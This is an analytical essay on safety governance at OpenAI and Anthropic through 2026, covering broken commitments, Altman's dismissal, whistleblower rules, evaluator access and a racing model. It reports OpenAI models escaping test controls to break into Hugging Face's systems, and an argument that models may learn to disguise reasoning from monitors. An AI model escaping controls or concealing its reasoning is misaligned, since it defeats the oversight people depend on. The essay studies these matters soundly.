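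The trial did not settle who had betrayed OpenAI's original purpose. OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) reports that the jury found Musk had sued too late and that the judge dismissed his claims. The witnesses also had money or reputations to protect. The early emails are better evidence of motive because the founders wrote them before they became enemies, although Altman was trying to recruit Musk, who had already spoken publicly about his fear of AI.

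### The promise to assist a rival

OpenAI's 2018 charter addressed the danger of a race to build AGI. In it, OpenAI committed to stop competing with and start assisting any "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" that came close to building AGI first. A typical trigger would be "a better-than-even chance of success in the next two years".

Few companies promise to give up their main business under any circumstances. But OpenAI kept the right to decide whether a rival was careful enough and close enough, and no outsider could hold it to the promise. In the charter, OpenAI also committed to staying at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, on the grounds that policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. As long as it stayed ahead of its rivals, it would never have to step aside.

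Staying ahead was expensive. Jakub Pachocki, now OpenAI's chief scientist, recalls that around 2017 the company concluded that progress came mainly from computing power, and sought much more computing power than it had planned to use. In 2019 the company created a structure that could take investors' money but limited their returns. OpenAI's *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented that limit and the promise to assist a rival as ways to keep the company's incentives aligned with a good outcome.

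OpenAI later weakened both safeguards or stopped mentioning them. It finished converting its business into a more conventional for-profit company in October 2025 and removed the word "safely" from its mission statement, according to *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026). Its new principles, issued in April 2026, left out the promise to step aside (Euronews, 2026). At the trial, OpenAI argued that its non-profit parent now holds a stake worth about $200 billion, so it has far more to spend on its mission than the founders could have raised from donors. That answers the complaint about money, but it doesn't address the promise, which concerned what OpenAI would do if a careful competitor got ahead.

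### The board dismisses Sam Altman

On 17 November 2023 OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman. OpenAI (2023) announced that he had not been "consistently candid" with the directors, which made it hard for them to do their job. Most directors were independent and owned no shares in the company, so that they could put the mission before profit. Altman returned after five days, following protests by employees, and two of the independent directors resigned.

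The law firm WilmerHale reviewed more than 30,000 documents for the reconstituted board and concluded that a loss of trust led to Altman's dismissal. According to the summary that OpenAI published in March 2024, concern about product safety or the pace of development was not the cause, although people often describe the episode as a fight between safety and commerce. WilmerHale also found that the directors had acted within their powers, but that Altman's conduct did not oblige them to remove him.

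Testimony at the trial supports the part about trust. Tasha McCauley, one of the directors who resigned, described lies, resistance to oversight and a "toxic culture" in which others copied Altman's dishonesty, according to The Mendocino Voice (2026). Mira Murati, the former chief technology officer, said that Altman told different people opposite things (Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026)). Sutskever had been thinking about his concerns for about a year before voting to dismiss Altman. Altman said "I believe so" when asked in court whether he was completely trustworthy.

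Directors do not run safety tests themselves, so they have to be able to believe what the chief executive tells them about safety. Musk's lawyer alleged that Altman had released a version of GPT-4 without a safety review and had falsely told others that it did not need one. The court never decided whether that was true.

The directors had the legal power to dismiss Altman but could not make the company work without him. WilmerHale found that they acted hastily, gave important people no notice and did not expect to destabilise the company. When INPO's president challenged the managers of Peach Bottom, he had the support of a regulator and an insurer, and the plant was already shut. OpenAI's directors had no such support, and many of the employees whose safety mission they were protecting wanted Altman back.

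### A fifth of the computing power

Four months before the dismissal, OpenAI had set up a "superalignment" team under Sutskever and the researcher Jan Leike to work out how to control superintelligence. The company admitted that it had no way to do this, and promised the team "20% of the compute we've secured to date over the next four years". AI researchers need compute, or computing power, to run experiments.

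The words "to date" limited the promise to 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had secured by mid-2023. If the company's computing power then grew tenfold, the promised amount would be only 2 per cent of the new total. Even so, half a dozen people familiar with the team's work told Fortune (2024) that it never received that allocation. They said managers gave it far less, from a general budget reassessed every quarter, and repeatedly turned down its requests for more.

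Sutskever and Leike resigned in May 2024. Leike wrote on X that he had long disagreed with OpenAI's leaders about priorities and that his team had sometimes struggled to get computing power. He said that "safety culture and processes" had "taken a back seat to shiny products". According to Goldman (2024), he also urged his former colleagues to "feel the AGI" and act with appropriate seriousness, and said he was counting on them to change the culture. OpenAI closed the team and moved its work into other research groups. Leike joined Anthropic.

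There is a reasonable case for spreading safety researchers around a company. If they work in a separate team, other staff may assume that safety is not their job, and the researchers may hear about a new model too late to influence it. But a separate team also has a leader who can complain in public when its budget does not arrive. After the reorganisation, outsiders would have found it much harder to notice that OpenAI had broken such a promise.

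Fortune (2024) reported that about half of OpenAI's safety-focused staff had left by August. Sources told the magazine that staff had been given only nine days to test GPT-4o before its launch. At the end of the year, OpenAI dissolved its AGI Readiness Team, which studied the risks of AGI and how to reduce them. Rosie Campbell, who worked on the team, testified that she resigned because she could not find another post at OpenAI where she could do the same work.

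Within two weeks of Leike's departure, OpenAI's board formed a safety and security committee that included Altman, as OpenAI (2024) announced. He left the committee that September. Under the company's *Preparedness Framework*, a group of senior staff recommends safeguards for powerful models, the company's leaders accept or reject the advice, and the board's committee oversees their decisions. Safety staff can therefore give formal advice, but the executives who want to release a model can still overrule them.

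### Exit agreements and the right to warn

Few of the people who left in early 2024 explained why. In May, Vox reported that one reason was an agreement OpenAI had asked departing employees to sign, which barred them from ever criticising the company or mentioning that the agreement existed. Those who refused risked losing shares they had already earned, which made up much of their pay. Daniel Kokotajlo, who had worked on AI governance, refused to sign, although he expected to lose most of his family's wealth.

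Secrecy made the agreements more effective, because outsiders could easily mistake a former employee's silence for satisfaction. Altman said that he was embarrassed, that he had not known about the threat to people's shares and that the company had never carried it out. OpenAI dropped the terms and released most former employees from their promises, and Kokotajlo kept his shares.

In June 2024, 13 current and former employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind published an open letter, "A Right to Warn about Advanced Artificial Intelligence". Only seven gave their names, according to South China Morning Post's *OpenAI, Google DeepMind employees sign open letter calling for whistle-blower protections*. They argued that without effective government oversight, employees were "among the few people who can hold them accountable", and that ordinary whistleblower laws were inadequate because they mainly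 protect people who report crimes. Much of what worried the signatories was legal. They asked AI companies to commit to four things:

1. Do not make or enforce agreements that forbid criticism over risks, or take away people's earned shares for it.
2. Give staff an anonymous way to raise concerns with the board, regulators and a suitable independent organisation.
3. Let staff discuss risks in public as long as they protect trade secrets.
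4. Do not retaliate against people who reveal confidential information about risks after other routes have failed.

The last request is the hardest for a company to accept, since an employee could misjudge a danger or publish details that help an attacker. The signatories partly met this objection by agreeing that people should first use an adequate anonymous process, once one existed. OpenAI had created an anonymous hotline for employees and contractors that March. But a company-run hotline covers only part of the second request, because the signatories also wanted reports to reach people the company does not employ.

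California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, puts some of this into law. It forbids developers of frontier models to punish certain employees, or use contracts to silence them, for reporting a specific and substantial danger of catastrophe to the authorities or to managers who can act on it. The largest developers must also run an anonymous internal reporting channel, give whistleblowers monthly updates, and brief directors on reports every quarter. California can also fine large developers for breaking their own safety frameworks, so employees can now report some conduct as unlawful that was legal in 2024.

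SB 53 is narrower than the letter. It protects staff whose job is to assess or manage the risk of serious safety incidents, so an engineer who happens to find a problem while building a product may have to rely on older, more general laws. The act also does not protect people who go to the press. Officials can fine a company that ignores a warning, but SB 53 does not let them halt a training run as the NRC shut Peach Bottom. European employees can use the Commission's new reporting channel, and the office that runs it has stronger powers.

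### After the Hugging Face incident

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped the controls on an internal test and broke into Hugging Face's systems. OpenAI called the incident a "warning shot" in *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and published a technical report. Two outside research groups, METR and Redwood Research, investigated separately and published their own report.

OpenAI admitted that one of its teams saw early signs of the behaviour in late May. The leaders who dealt with a related security problem in early July did not know how significant those signs were, and testing resumed. Diane Vaughan found similar structural secrecy at NASA. OpenAI also had monitoring software that could have caught the problem, but had not applied it to these tests. OpenAI calculates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the models reached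 Hugging Face.

The company has since written clearer rules about when to escalate a concern and who can stop a training run or allow it to restart. When its monitoring software raises the most serious kind of alert, staff are expected to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is a false alarm. At least under the written rules, uncertainty is now a reason for OpenAI to stop, whereas Thiokol's engineers had to prove that *Challenger* was unsafe.

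OpenAI also slowed down. Its *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, describes a two-week pause in one stage of training for its newest models. The largest planned run of that kind remained on hold while the company tested its safeguards on a smaller scale. Monitoring adds roughly 20 per cent to the computing power the monitored work needs. This figure is not comparable with the superalignment team's 20 per cent, which was a share of a fixed stock. Safety staff do not have to ask for the monitoring power each quarter, because it is used whenever a monitored model runs.

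This was the first time OpenAI had paused any development over safety, according to Fortune (2026). The company told reporters that its new safeguards were "not a direct reaction" to the Hugging Face incident, though the incident had made them more urgent. OpenAI had separately found signs that a forthcoming model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level of hacking ability in its Preparedness Framework, a level that requires strong safeguards even during development. A limit that OpenAI had set in writing beforehand appears to have helped delay its work at a time of intense competition, unlike the launch constraint that NASA waived six times.

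The delay had limits too. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) reports that OpenAI was already rewriting the framework as its models approached the thresholds. OpenAI says it wants the new version to cover more of the training process, which could make the framework stricter, but the company will again choose the terms. On 28 August, OpenAI began training a model significantly more powerful than Astra. Its *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed on 1 September that Astra was at the Critical level, and the company released the model two days later with additional safeguards.

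### The chief scientist's case against racing

In *An Alien Mind*, published on 6 September, Pachocki (2026) argues that developers grow AI systems more than they design them, so nobody fully understands the result. A model that behaves well in training may behave differently in new situations, and more capable models encounter more of them. Developers therefore have to watch closely for bad behaviour, and OpenAI has relied mainly on reading the reasoning a model writes out before it acts.

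Pachocki says that method is becoming less reliable. Newer models mix their reasoning with messages to people and other systems, which developers have to correct, and this correction may teach a model to disguise its thoughts. Models are also getting better at manipulating their own reasoning, and can do more without writing it down. He concludes that "no lab has solved alignment and monitoring to a sufficient degree" to keep expanding at full speed responsibly for much longer.

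He thinks the best argument for continuing quickly is that people will need powerful, well-aligned AI to protect computer systems from dangerous AI. But he does not think this excuses recklessness, and writes that "racing forward at all costs seems absurd" to anyone who has taken in the stakes. He expects and hopes that voluntary slowdowns will become common. After that, he wants governments or outside auditors to enforce the same safety limits on every developer.

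Yet Pachocki also says OpenAI is directing its research towards AI that improves itself, because he believes this is the only way to stay at the frontier. Altman made a similar argument for starting the company in 2015, and the charter repeated it in 2018. Pachocki's position is consistent if a slowdown has to be collective, since a company that stops alone may only lose its influence. But it also means his concern does little to restrain OpenAI until its rivals or a government agree to act. According to Fortune (2026), the company said people still decide whether to "scale, pause, or deploy systems", although AI agents now do much of the troubleshooting for its researchers.

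OpenAI's lobbying seems at odds with its chief scientist's call for auditors. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* quotes New York legislator Alex Bores accusing technology companies of saying one thing and paying lobbyists to do the opposite. He pointed to OpenAI's efforts to weaken or defeat proposals for compulsory outside audits in Massachusetts and other states. The company says it is developing safeguards that governments do not yet require, including a policy on publicly reporting serious incidents. It still did not have that policy in September.

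Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* that Jacob Coxon wrote that month that OpenAI's staff "have not deeply internalized the civilizational stakes". Coxon had worked at OpenAI before joining and then leaving Anthropic. This is one former employee's impression, and Pachocki is an obvious exception, as are the OpenAI researchers who signed the July appeal for the means to slow AI down. Leike had a similar worry about his colleagues two years earlier. But the team he had led understood the stakes very well and still could not get the computing power the company had promised it.

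## Anthropic, a company founded on concern about AI

When Jan Leike worked at OpenAI, he had to request computing power from executives who had other priorities. He then joined Anthropic, where the executives share his concern about AI safety. Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI in 2021 to found Anthropic. Associated Press' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026) notes that the company has presented itself ever since as the most safety-minded of the leading AI companies. Its record helps to show what concern for safety can achieve when the people who decide what to train share it.

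Amodei, the chief executive, was a biologist before he moved into AI in 2014, hoping that it would speed up medical research. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) recalls wondering whether to work in the field at all. He decided that the danger depended on how carefully developers trained and tested their models, and on whether they would hold one back. A careful company could even reduce the danger from other companies' models if those companies copied its choices.

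### The race to the top

Amodei calls this process the "race to the top", by which he means competition in which companies copy each other's safety practices to win staff and customers. He does not mean rushing to build safe AI before somebody else builds unsafe AI. His main example is recruitment. Many people have joined Anthropic because of a responsible practice, and when they accept, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down which practice it was. He writes that once a few recruits have done this, the other companies become much more interested in the practice "almost without fail".

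A company that responds in this way may be no more worried than before and may only want to stop losing engineers. That incentive is extrinsic, like the embarrassment of a poor INPO rating, and it works only while enough sought-after researchers care how their employer behaves. Shahar Avin expected in 2017 that scarce researchers would have this kind of power over their employers.

Amodei doesn't name a company that changed its mind or the practice it adopted, and he has an interest in believing the method works. Published policies are easier to check. In September 2023 Anthropic became the first company to publish a safety framework, its Responsible Scaling Policy. Williams and Freund count 11 other companies that have since adopted similar frameworks, and say these helped shape laws in California, New York and the European Union (*Anthropic's RSP v3.0*). Governments were pressing companies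 for such policies at the same time, so Anthropic's example may not be the only reason other companies adopted them. But even CA23 (2026), a critic, grants in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy* that Anthropic has probably improved some of its competitors' safety practices.

When another company copies one of Anthropic's safety commitments, its version can be weaker. In September 2026 Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic with access like an employee's, and Sam Altman promised the same for OpenAI. On 16 November OpenAI signed agreements with four outside assessors. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, is pleased that OpenAI did this voluntarily, but points out that it falls short of what Altman had promised. Anthropic's example was not the only influence, since OpenAI presented the agreements as fulfilling the White House Accord on Super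 Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent auditors or evaluators.

Competition for customers can also work against safety. In October 2026 Amodei replied to criticism from Nathan Calvin of Encode AI, an advocacy group, by listing nine decisions that he said had made AI safer at a commercial cost to Anthropic. According to *I take responsibility* (Constantin, 2026), one was to keep strict safeguards against biological misuse, even though competitors sometimes use that strictness to promote their own models. Another was to delay the general release of Anthropic's Mythos-class models, which it had in February, until June, when it had stronger safeguards against their use for hacking. Until then it shared them only with a few partners that protect computer systems from attack. Amodei wrote that Anthropic had probably lost much of a lead of several months because of the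 delay.

### The promise to pause

In February 2026, the month when Anthropic first had the Mythos-class models, it also withdrew a general promise to hold models back. Earlier versions of its Responsible Scaling Policy had defined levels of AI capability and the protections that each level required. If Anthropic could not put the protections in place before a model reached the next level, it would pause development and release. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), version 3.0, took effect on 24 February without that promise. Williams and Freund describe several other changes:

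| Subject | Earlier versions | Version 3.0 |
|---|---|---|
| Security strong enough to stop foreign states stealing a model | A commitment for higher capability levels | A recommendation for the whole industry |
| AI that automates AI research | Anthropic would explain how it had made the risk acceptable once a model could replace a junior researcher | The threshold is AI that packs two years of progress, at the 2018–2024 pace, into one; such an explanation is only a recommendation |
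| Public reporting | Mainly reports on individual models | Adds a report on overall risk every three to six months, which can cover unreleased models |
| Competitors with better protections | No general promise to match them | Anthropic will try to match them if the cost is similar |

Anthropic's main reason was that the danger depends on what every developer does. If it alone stopped, less careful companies would overtake it, and it would lose its ability to do safety research. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* quotes an executive who saw no sense in making "unilateral commitments" if "competitors are blazing ahead". Anthropic also argued that the old policy discouraged honesty, because admitting that a model had reached a threshold could force the company to take expensive precautions or pause. This gave it a reason to decide that the model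 had not reached the threshold.

The promise was always weaker than it sounded. The first version of the policy let Anthropic loosen its restrictions in an "extreme emergency", and the second let it do so if a competitor was about to pass one of the thresholds without equivalent protections. But Mowshowitz reports in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that many outsiders who follow the company closely thought it had broken its commitments.

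Williams and Freund disliked the change at first, then came to see it more favourably. Anthropic kept all its existing protections, and Williams and Freund think it is better for a company to be honest about its limits than to leave in place a promise it would not honour. They still expect the change to make Anthropic more likely to release a model with unacceptable risks. They also worry that other companies will use it as an excuse to weaken their own frameworks.

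According to Semafor, a board member wrote that the new policy was more flexible than "tying [ourselves] to the mast". Odysseus had his sailors tie him to the mast because he knew he would want to steer towards the Sirens when he heard them, which is a good argument for the old policy. Raymond Arnold similarly argued in 2023 that a company has to prepare to stop before the pressure arrives.

### Jacob Coxon's resignation

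In September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had been at Anthropic for four months, resigned and wrote on X that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI was "acting responsibly". His posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. He thought OpenAI's staff had not taken in the stakes. Nolan reports that he thought Anthropic's staff understood the risks well but were "locked in a race to get there first", because they believed no competitor would be as responsible.

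Coxon criticised Anthropic's strategy but did not accuse it of breaking its rules. In *Scoop*, an interview with Axios, he said he had not seen the company compromise safety to outlast its competitors. He feared that it would later, because pressure to race makes companies cut corners or skip steps in overseeing their models. Four months is not long to look for such compromises, but his warning did cost him money, because he left two months before he would have received any of his Anthropic shares. He still had shares in OpenAI.

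Two senior colleagues publicly supported parts of what he had written. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that staff really do believe AI could kill everyone, and put the chance above 10 per cent within the next decade. He added that Anthropic did not yet have a plan for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to get one. Samuel Marks, who leads its Cognitive Oversight team, wrote in a personal capacity that researchers had only "methods that can nudge AIs towards better behavior". He thought companies kept building AI because of commercial pressure and fear of less responsible competitors.

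Marks also wrote that "the more senior the employee, the more concerned they are". This is his impression, not a survey result. If he is right, AI companies have the opposite problem to NASA's, where managers thought a disaster far less likely than their engineers did. Vaughan's concept of structural secrecy could not explain why a company continues when its most senior people are the most concerned.

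Hubinger and Marks both worked for Anthropic when they posted, so at least some of its staff feel able to criticise their industry in public. Mrinank Sharma, who had led the company's Safeguards Research Team, resigned earlier with a letter warning that the world was "in peril", but Landymore, in *Doom and Gloom*, found almost no specifics in it. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, describes the company's safety culture as relatively strong but still inadequate.

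### Amodei's case for slowing down

On 12 September, a few days after Coxon resigned, Amodei called for the whole industry to slow down. *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) gives two reasons. AI had been advancing much faster since about that summer, mainly because it was helping to build the next generation of AI. And after OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face, Amodei feared that a group of AI agents that was more capable but no better aligned could take over the entire internet within six to twelve months.

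Amodei wrote that every frontier AI company should act as if the Hugging Face incident had happened to it, and acknowledged similar but less severe incidents at Anthropic. By contrast, nuclear operators abroad had often reacted to accidents by saying their own reactors were different.

He still thought the 2023 call for a pause had made little sense. The models of that time were too weak to show how a dangerous AI might behave, so he compared studying them to learning about human psychology from bacteria. Researchers could now learn a great deal from existing models, and he believed that an extra year or two spent on alignment could greatly reduce the danger. He proposed three steps:

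1. Every frontier AI company gives outside evaluators continuous access like an employee's.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits to the speed of progress, with help from governments where the law makes this difficult.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, while taking seriously the difficulty of checking compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately, without waiting for anyone else. It went further in November. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company had delayed pretraining of its next model by at least six weeks. Pretraining is the long first stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data. Anthropic mainly wanted time to improve the model's alignment and to protect its weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy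 it. Amodei said that no security incident had forced the delay and that he would extend it if necessary.

Anthropic also planned to try waiting 14 days after training any model that advances the frontier before using it in research to make later models more capable. Amodei called this a small first step towards a speed limit on AI that improves itself.

Shaya Zarkesh led a research infrastructure team at Anthropic until he resigned around August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues* (2026), he adds that the company moved a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety work. This might avoid the trouble that Arnold expected if a pause left researchers idle.

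Amodei called the six-week delay very substantial, because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. CA23 expects Anthropic's lead to be less than a month when it most needs one, which would make six weeks an even larger sacrifice. But outsiders don't know when the training would otherwise have begun, so they have to take the company's word for the length of the delay. Amodei announced the delay less than two weeks after Anthropic's shares began trading, when he had new investors to reassure.

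His November essay also proposed a law that would require risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, and limits on the pace of AI. He wanted states to be free to go further in most areas. A draft bill from Anthropic that leaked in October would have overridden so much state law that Mowshowitz did not think it was clearly better than no bill. As with OpenAI, the company's work on legislation did not always match the worries it expressed in public.

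### Outside evaluators at Anthropic

Outside evaluators used to do most of their testing just before a model's release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which happened much earlier in development. Much of the danger also depends on a company's procedures, such as whether its monitoring covers every internal use of a model.

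METR did its first review that autumn without the new kind of access. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) relied only on the company's internal report from August. Anthropic could have vetoed or redacted the review but removed nothing. The company had concluded that, as of July, its models' misalignment posed a low risk of catastrophe. The reviewers' best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or alignment training.

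METR called Anthropic's report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that the company's methods would detect a higher risk. Examples missing from the public version also led it to think that Anthropic's monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. METR thought the limits of the technology were doing more to prevent a catastrophe than the precautions were, even at a company where concern about AI is widespread.

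Those limits were shrinking quickly. On 5 November, METR published a second assessment, based on interviews with staff and about 11 weeks of access to internal data. *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* (Chan and Huamani, 2026) reports METR's estimate that Anthropic's models were improving at well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year earlier. METR thought the likely reason was help from AI itself, and it ruled out growth in computing power as the cause. It also found that Anthropic's public report understated the acceleration.

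METR warned that the estimate might not apply to messier work, and its staff disagreed about parts of the evidence. The assessment also ended before Amodei announced the training delay, so it does not show whether his call for a slowdown had any effect.

METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but says it is plausible that they had already crossed the company's early-warning threshold. Even if models reached the full threshold for automated research, the February policy only required Anthropic to pursue the relevant goals on a public list, which the company said were not hard commitments. The changelog in Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* lists four further revisions by 8 July.

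Evaluators with this much access learn things they cannot publish. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, although METR could still share its main conclusions about risk. Anthropic said it wanted to remove confidential information that could speed up other developers. That reason is sensible if other developers are dangerous, but the redactions also protect Anthropic's lead, and readers cannot judge which purpose mattered more.

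Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced in October that METR staff were starting to receive access similar to an employee's. According to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026), Anthropic gave the six staff members equipment and office space. The company was also working with SecureBio and Accenture, and wanted evaluators who owned none of its shares and did not depend on it financially.

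*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) concludes that it is not, because METR has too few staff, some of them have close social ties to people at AI companies, and Anthropic can take back any authority it grants. Gyges argues that similar ties would disqualify many accountants from auditing a company. METR relies on donations and takes no payment for its evaluations, but it receives free use of the companies' models.

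METR's reports partly answer this objection, since they criticised the company's methods and said the company had understated how fast it was moving. The complaint about authority is harder to answer. Anthropic's evaluators can tell the public that something is wrong, subject to the redactions, but they cannot stop a training run. INPO's inspectors could not close a plant either, but they had the backing of a regulator that could.

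### Whether concern speeds up the race

Zarkesh believes that Anthropic's leaders are sincere, and that their sincerity makes it harder for them to slow down. People who believe their company is the most likely to act well have an unselfish reason to keep it ahead, so they demand a very good argument for any safety measure that might let a competitor overtake them. Someone who only wanted to get rich would have less reason to see falling behind as a danger to humanity.

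He sees this in how the company's aims changed. At first Anthropic was unsure whether to do capabilities research. It then planned to stay near the frontier without advancing it, and eventually came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. Zarkesh counts the dropped promise to pause among the safety policies that gave way to competition.

The belief also depends on thinking badly of other companies. If OpenAI turned out to be nearly as careful, Anthropic would have less excuse for racing it, so Anthropic's staff have a reason not to notice signs that OpenAI is careful. Zarkesh says he found it deeply unsettling to consider that work he was proud of might have made the world worse, and that he did not see how much he had been rationalising until he left. Coxon spoke of what sometimes felt like "excessive paranoia" about OpenAI and China. Both men had resigned, so they may be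 more critical than the colleagues who stayed.

This distrust could make a joint slowdown harder. In November OpenAI published its models' perplexity, a measure of how well they predict text. Companies usually guard this figure closely. Zarkesh calls its publication an olive branch, because companies might use the measure to agree on a speed limit. He accepts that perplexity is only a rough guide to danger and that OpenAI may favour it out of self-interest. But any other measure would have flaws too, and he fears that Anthropic will always find a reasonable objection and be unable to tell whether it is acting out of self-interest.

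Several companies can each believe they are the safest, but at most one can be right. Altman wanted someone other than Google to build AI first. Amodei and his colleagues then left OpenAI to build it more carefully, which gave both companies another competitor. Zarkesh thinks Anthropic has sped up the race considerably by advancing the frontier, putting pressure on Google and OpenAI, and producing models whose outputs Chinese developers have used to train their own.

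An older criticism is that Anthropic's founders were already "moderate accelerationists" at OpenAI. Amodei co-led the team that developed GPT-2 and GPT-3. According to the journalist Karen Hao, he argued that OpenAI should enlarge its language models as fast as possible but delay releasing them, so that it could use its lead to work on safety. OpenAI trained GPT-3 on 10,000 specialised chips at a time when researchers considered a few dozen a lot. The result convinced DeepMind to put more resources into large language models, and researchers at Meta pressed their leaders to do the same.

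Amodei's defenders can reply that somebody else would soon have built such models anyway, but Google was cautious. Its leaders rejected a proposal to pool the company's computing power for one giant model and changed course only after ChatGPT appeared. Critics guess that OpenAI made a product like ChatGPT arrive at least a few years sooner. No one can check that figure, but the concern of Anthropic's founders clearly did not make them slow down at OpenAI.

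Amodei accepts part of the criticism. In his November essay he writes that a leading company can do more to pull the others upwards, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He says Anthropic has surely made many mistakes in handling this tension, but that its record supports the strategy, because it has repeatedly given up revenue or much of its lead for safety. He also says the race to the top still works to some extent for a company that is not in front. That weakens the case for staying in the lead, though a company far behind would presumably have little influence.

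The delays to Mythos and the next training run show that Anthropic will give up part of a lead, but not that it would give up its place among the leaders. Zarkesh found it most reluctant to make that kind of decision. Amodei considers a pause neither feasible nor desirable, partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build powerful AI first. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that AI could not be built safely, but the policy it adopted in February has no rule for deciding when that point has come.

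## The 2026 staff appeal for the means to slow AI

Many people at OpenAI and Anthropic fear that AI is advancing too quickly, but neither company wants to slow down for long while its competitors carry on. On 28 July 2026, a week after OpenAI disclosed the break-in at Hugging Face, employees of several competing companies raised this problem with the US government in an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier* (2026). They wrote that the leading companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, and that AI might then improve faster than people can understand or control it. They said the world might need "the option to buy time", but that every company and country was under pressure not to slow down alone.

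The signatories' one request was that the government support an international effort to develop the tools for pacing, which means deliberately limiting how fast AI capabilities advance so that safety work can keep up. They did not list the tools. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that the companies wanted neutral, government-backed guidance that would apply the same rules to everyone at once, and a way to verify that a slowdown was happening.

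On the first day, 1,134 AI staff signed the appeal, which asked the US for a way to pace AI (Stan, 2026). By 2 August the number had reached 1,324, according to the software developer Simon Willison (2026). The signatories included Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and Anca Dragan, who leads AI safety at Google DeepMind. Jan Leike and Ilya Sutskever, who had led OpenAI's superalignment team, also signed.

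The companies supported the letter too. Anthropic had called in June for a globally coordinated way to pause AI. In a statement quoted by Mowshowitz in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter Calls For Being Able to Pace*, OpenAI accepted that the world may one day need to pace AI and offered to help develop the means. Sam Altman said that OpenAI had helped to shape the letter's wording. Given this support, the letter was probably not a revolt by staff against their employers.

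The signatories asked for the means to slow AI, but did not ask any company to slow down now, although some news outlets described the letter as a call for a slowdown, as ABC11 did in *Employees at the world's biggest AI companies are calling for a slowdown* (2026). Peter Wildeford of the AI Policy Network, who had talked to many of them, told Nolan that "they don't want a pause", only the ability to have one later. A few wanted more. Leo Gao of OpenAI compared the race to a runaway nuclear chain reaction and wrote that "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, chief scientist of the start-up Thinking Machines, hoped that companies would start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

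In Baum's terms, the signers already had an intrinsic motive and were asking for an extrinsic measure. They could sign the appeal and keep working on the next model, whereas the biologists who wrote the Berg letter in 1974 had put off their own experiments when they asked others to do the same.

### Why worried companies may still race

Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) compares the companies to players in a prisoner's dilemma, where each does better by acting selfishly, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if they had cooperated. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) had already described such a race mathematically.

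In their model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team chooses a safety level, *s*, between 0 and 1, which is the chance that its AI will be safe if it wins. Precautions slow a team down, so its score is its capability minus *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. A team values its own safe AI at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's safe AI at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity, or how much the team minds a rival winning. A team with an *e* of 0 does not care who wins, while a team with an *e* of 1 considers a rival's safe AI as bad as a disaster.

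Suppose two equally capable companies both keep *s* at 0.9 and have an even chance of winning. A safe AI is worth 1 to the winner and 1 − *e* to the loser, so each company can expect 0.9 × (1 + 1 − *e*) ÷ 2, or 0.45(2 − *e*). If one cuts *s* to 0.8, it wins for certain and can expect 0.8, which is more than 0.45(2 − *e*) when *e* is above about 0.22. By making this cut, the company knowingly doubles the chance of a disaster from 10 to 20 per cent, although it wants to avoid one as much as its rival does.

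The rival can cut its precautions too. If 0.9 and 0.8 are the only choices, a company can expect the following:

| | *e* = 0.5, rival stays at 0.9 | *e* = 0.5, rival cuts to 0.8 | *e* = 0.1, rival stays at 0.9 | *e* = 0.1, rival cuts to 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stay at 0.9 | 0.675 | 0.40 | 0.855 | 0.72 |
| Cut to 0.8 | 0.80 | 0.60 | 0.80 | 0.76 |

When *e* is 0.5, a company does better by cutting precautions whatever its rival does, yet each company gets 0.60 if both cut and 0.675 if neither does, which makes this a prisoner's dilemma. When *e* is 0.1, a company does best to match what it expects its rival to do, whether that is keeping precautions or cutting them. Distrust can therefore start a race even between companies that hardly mind losing.

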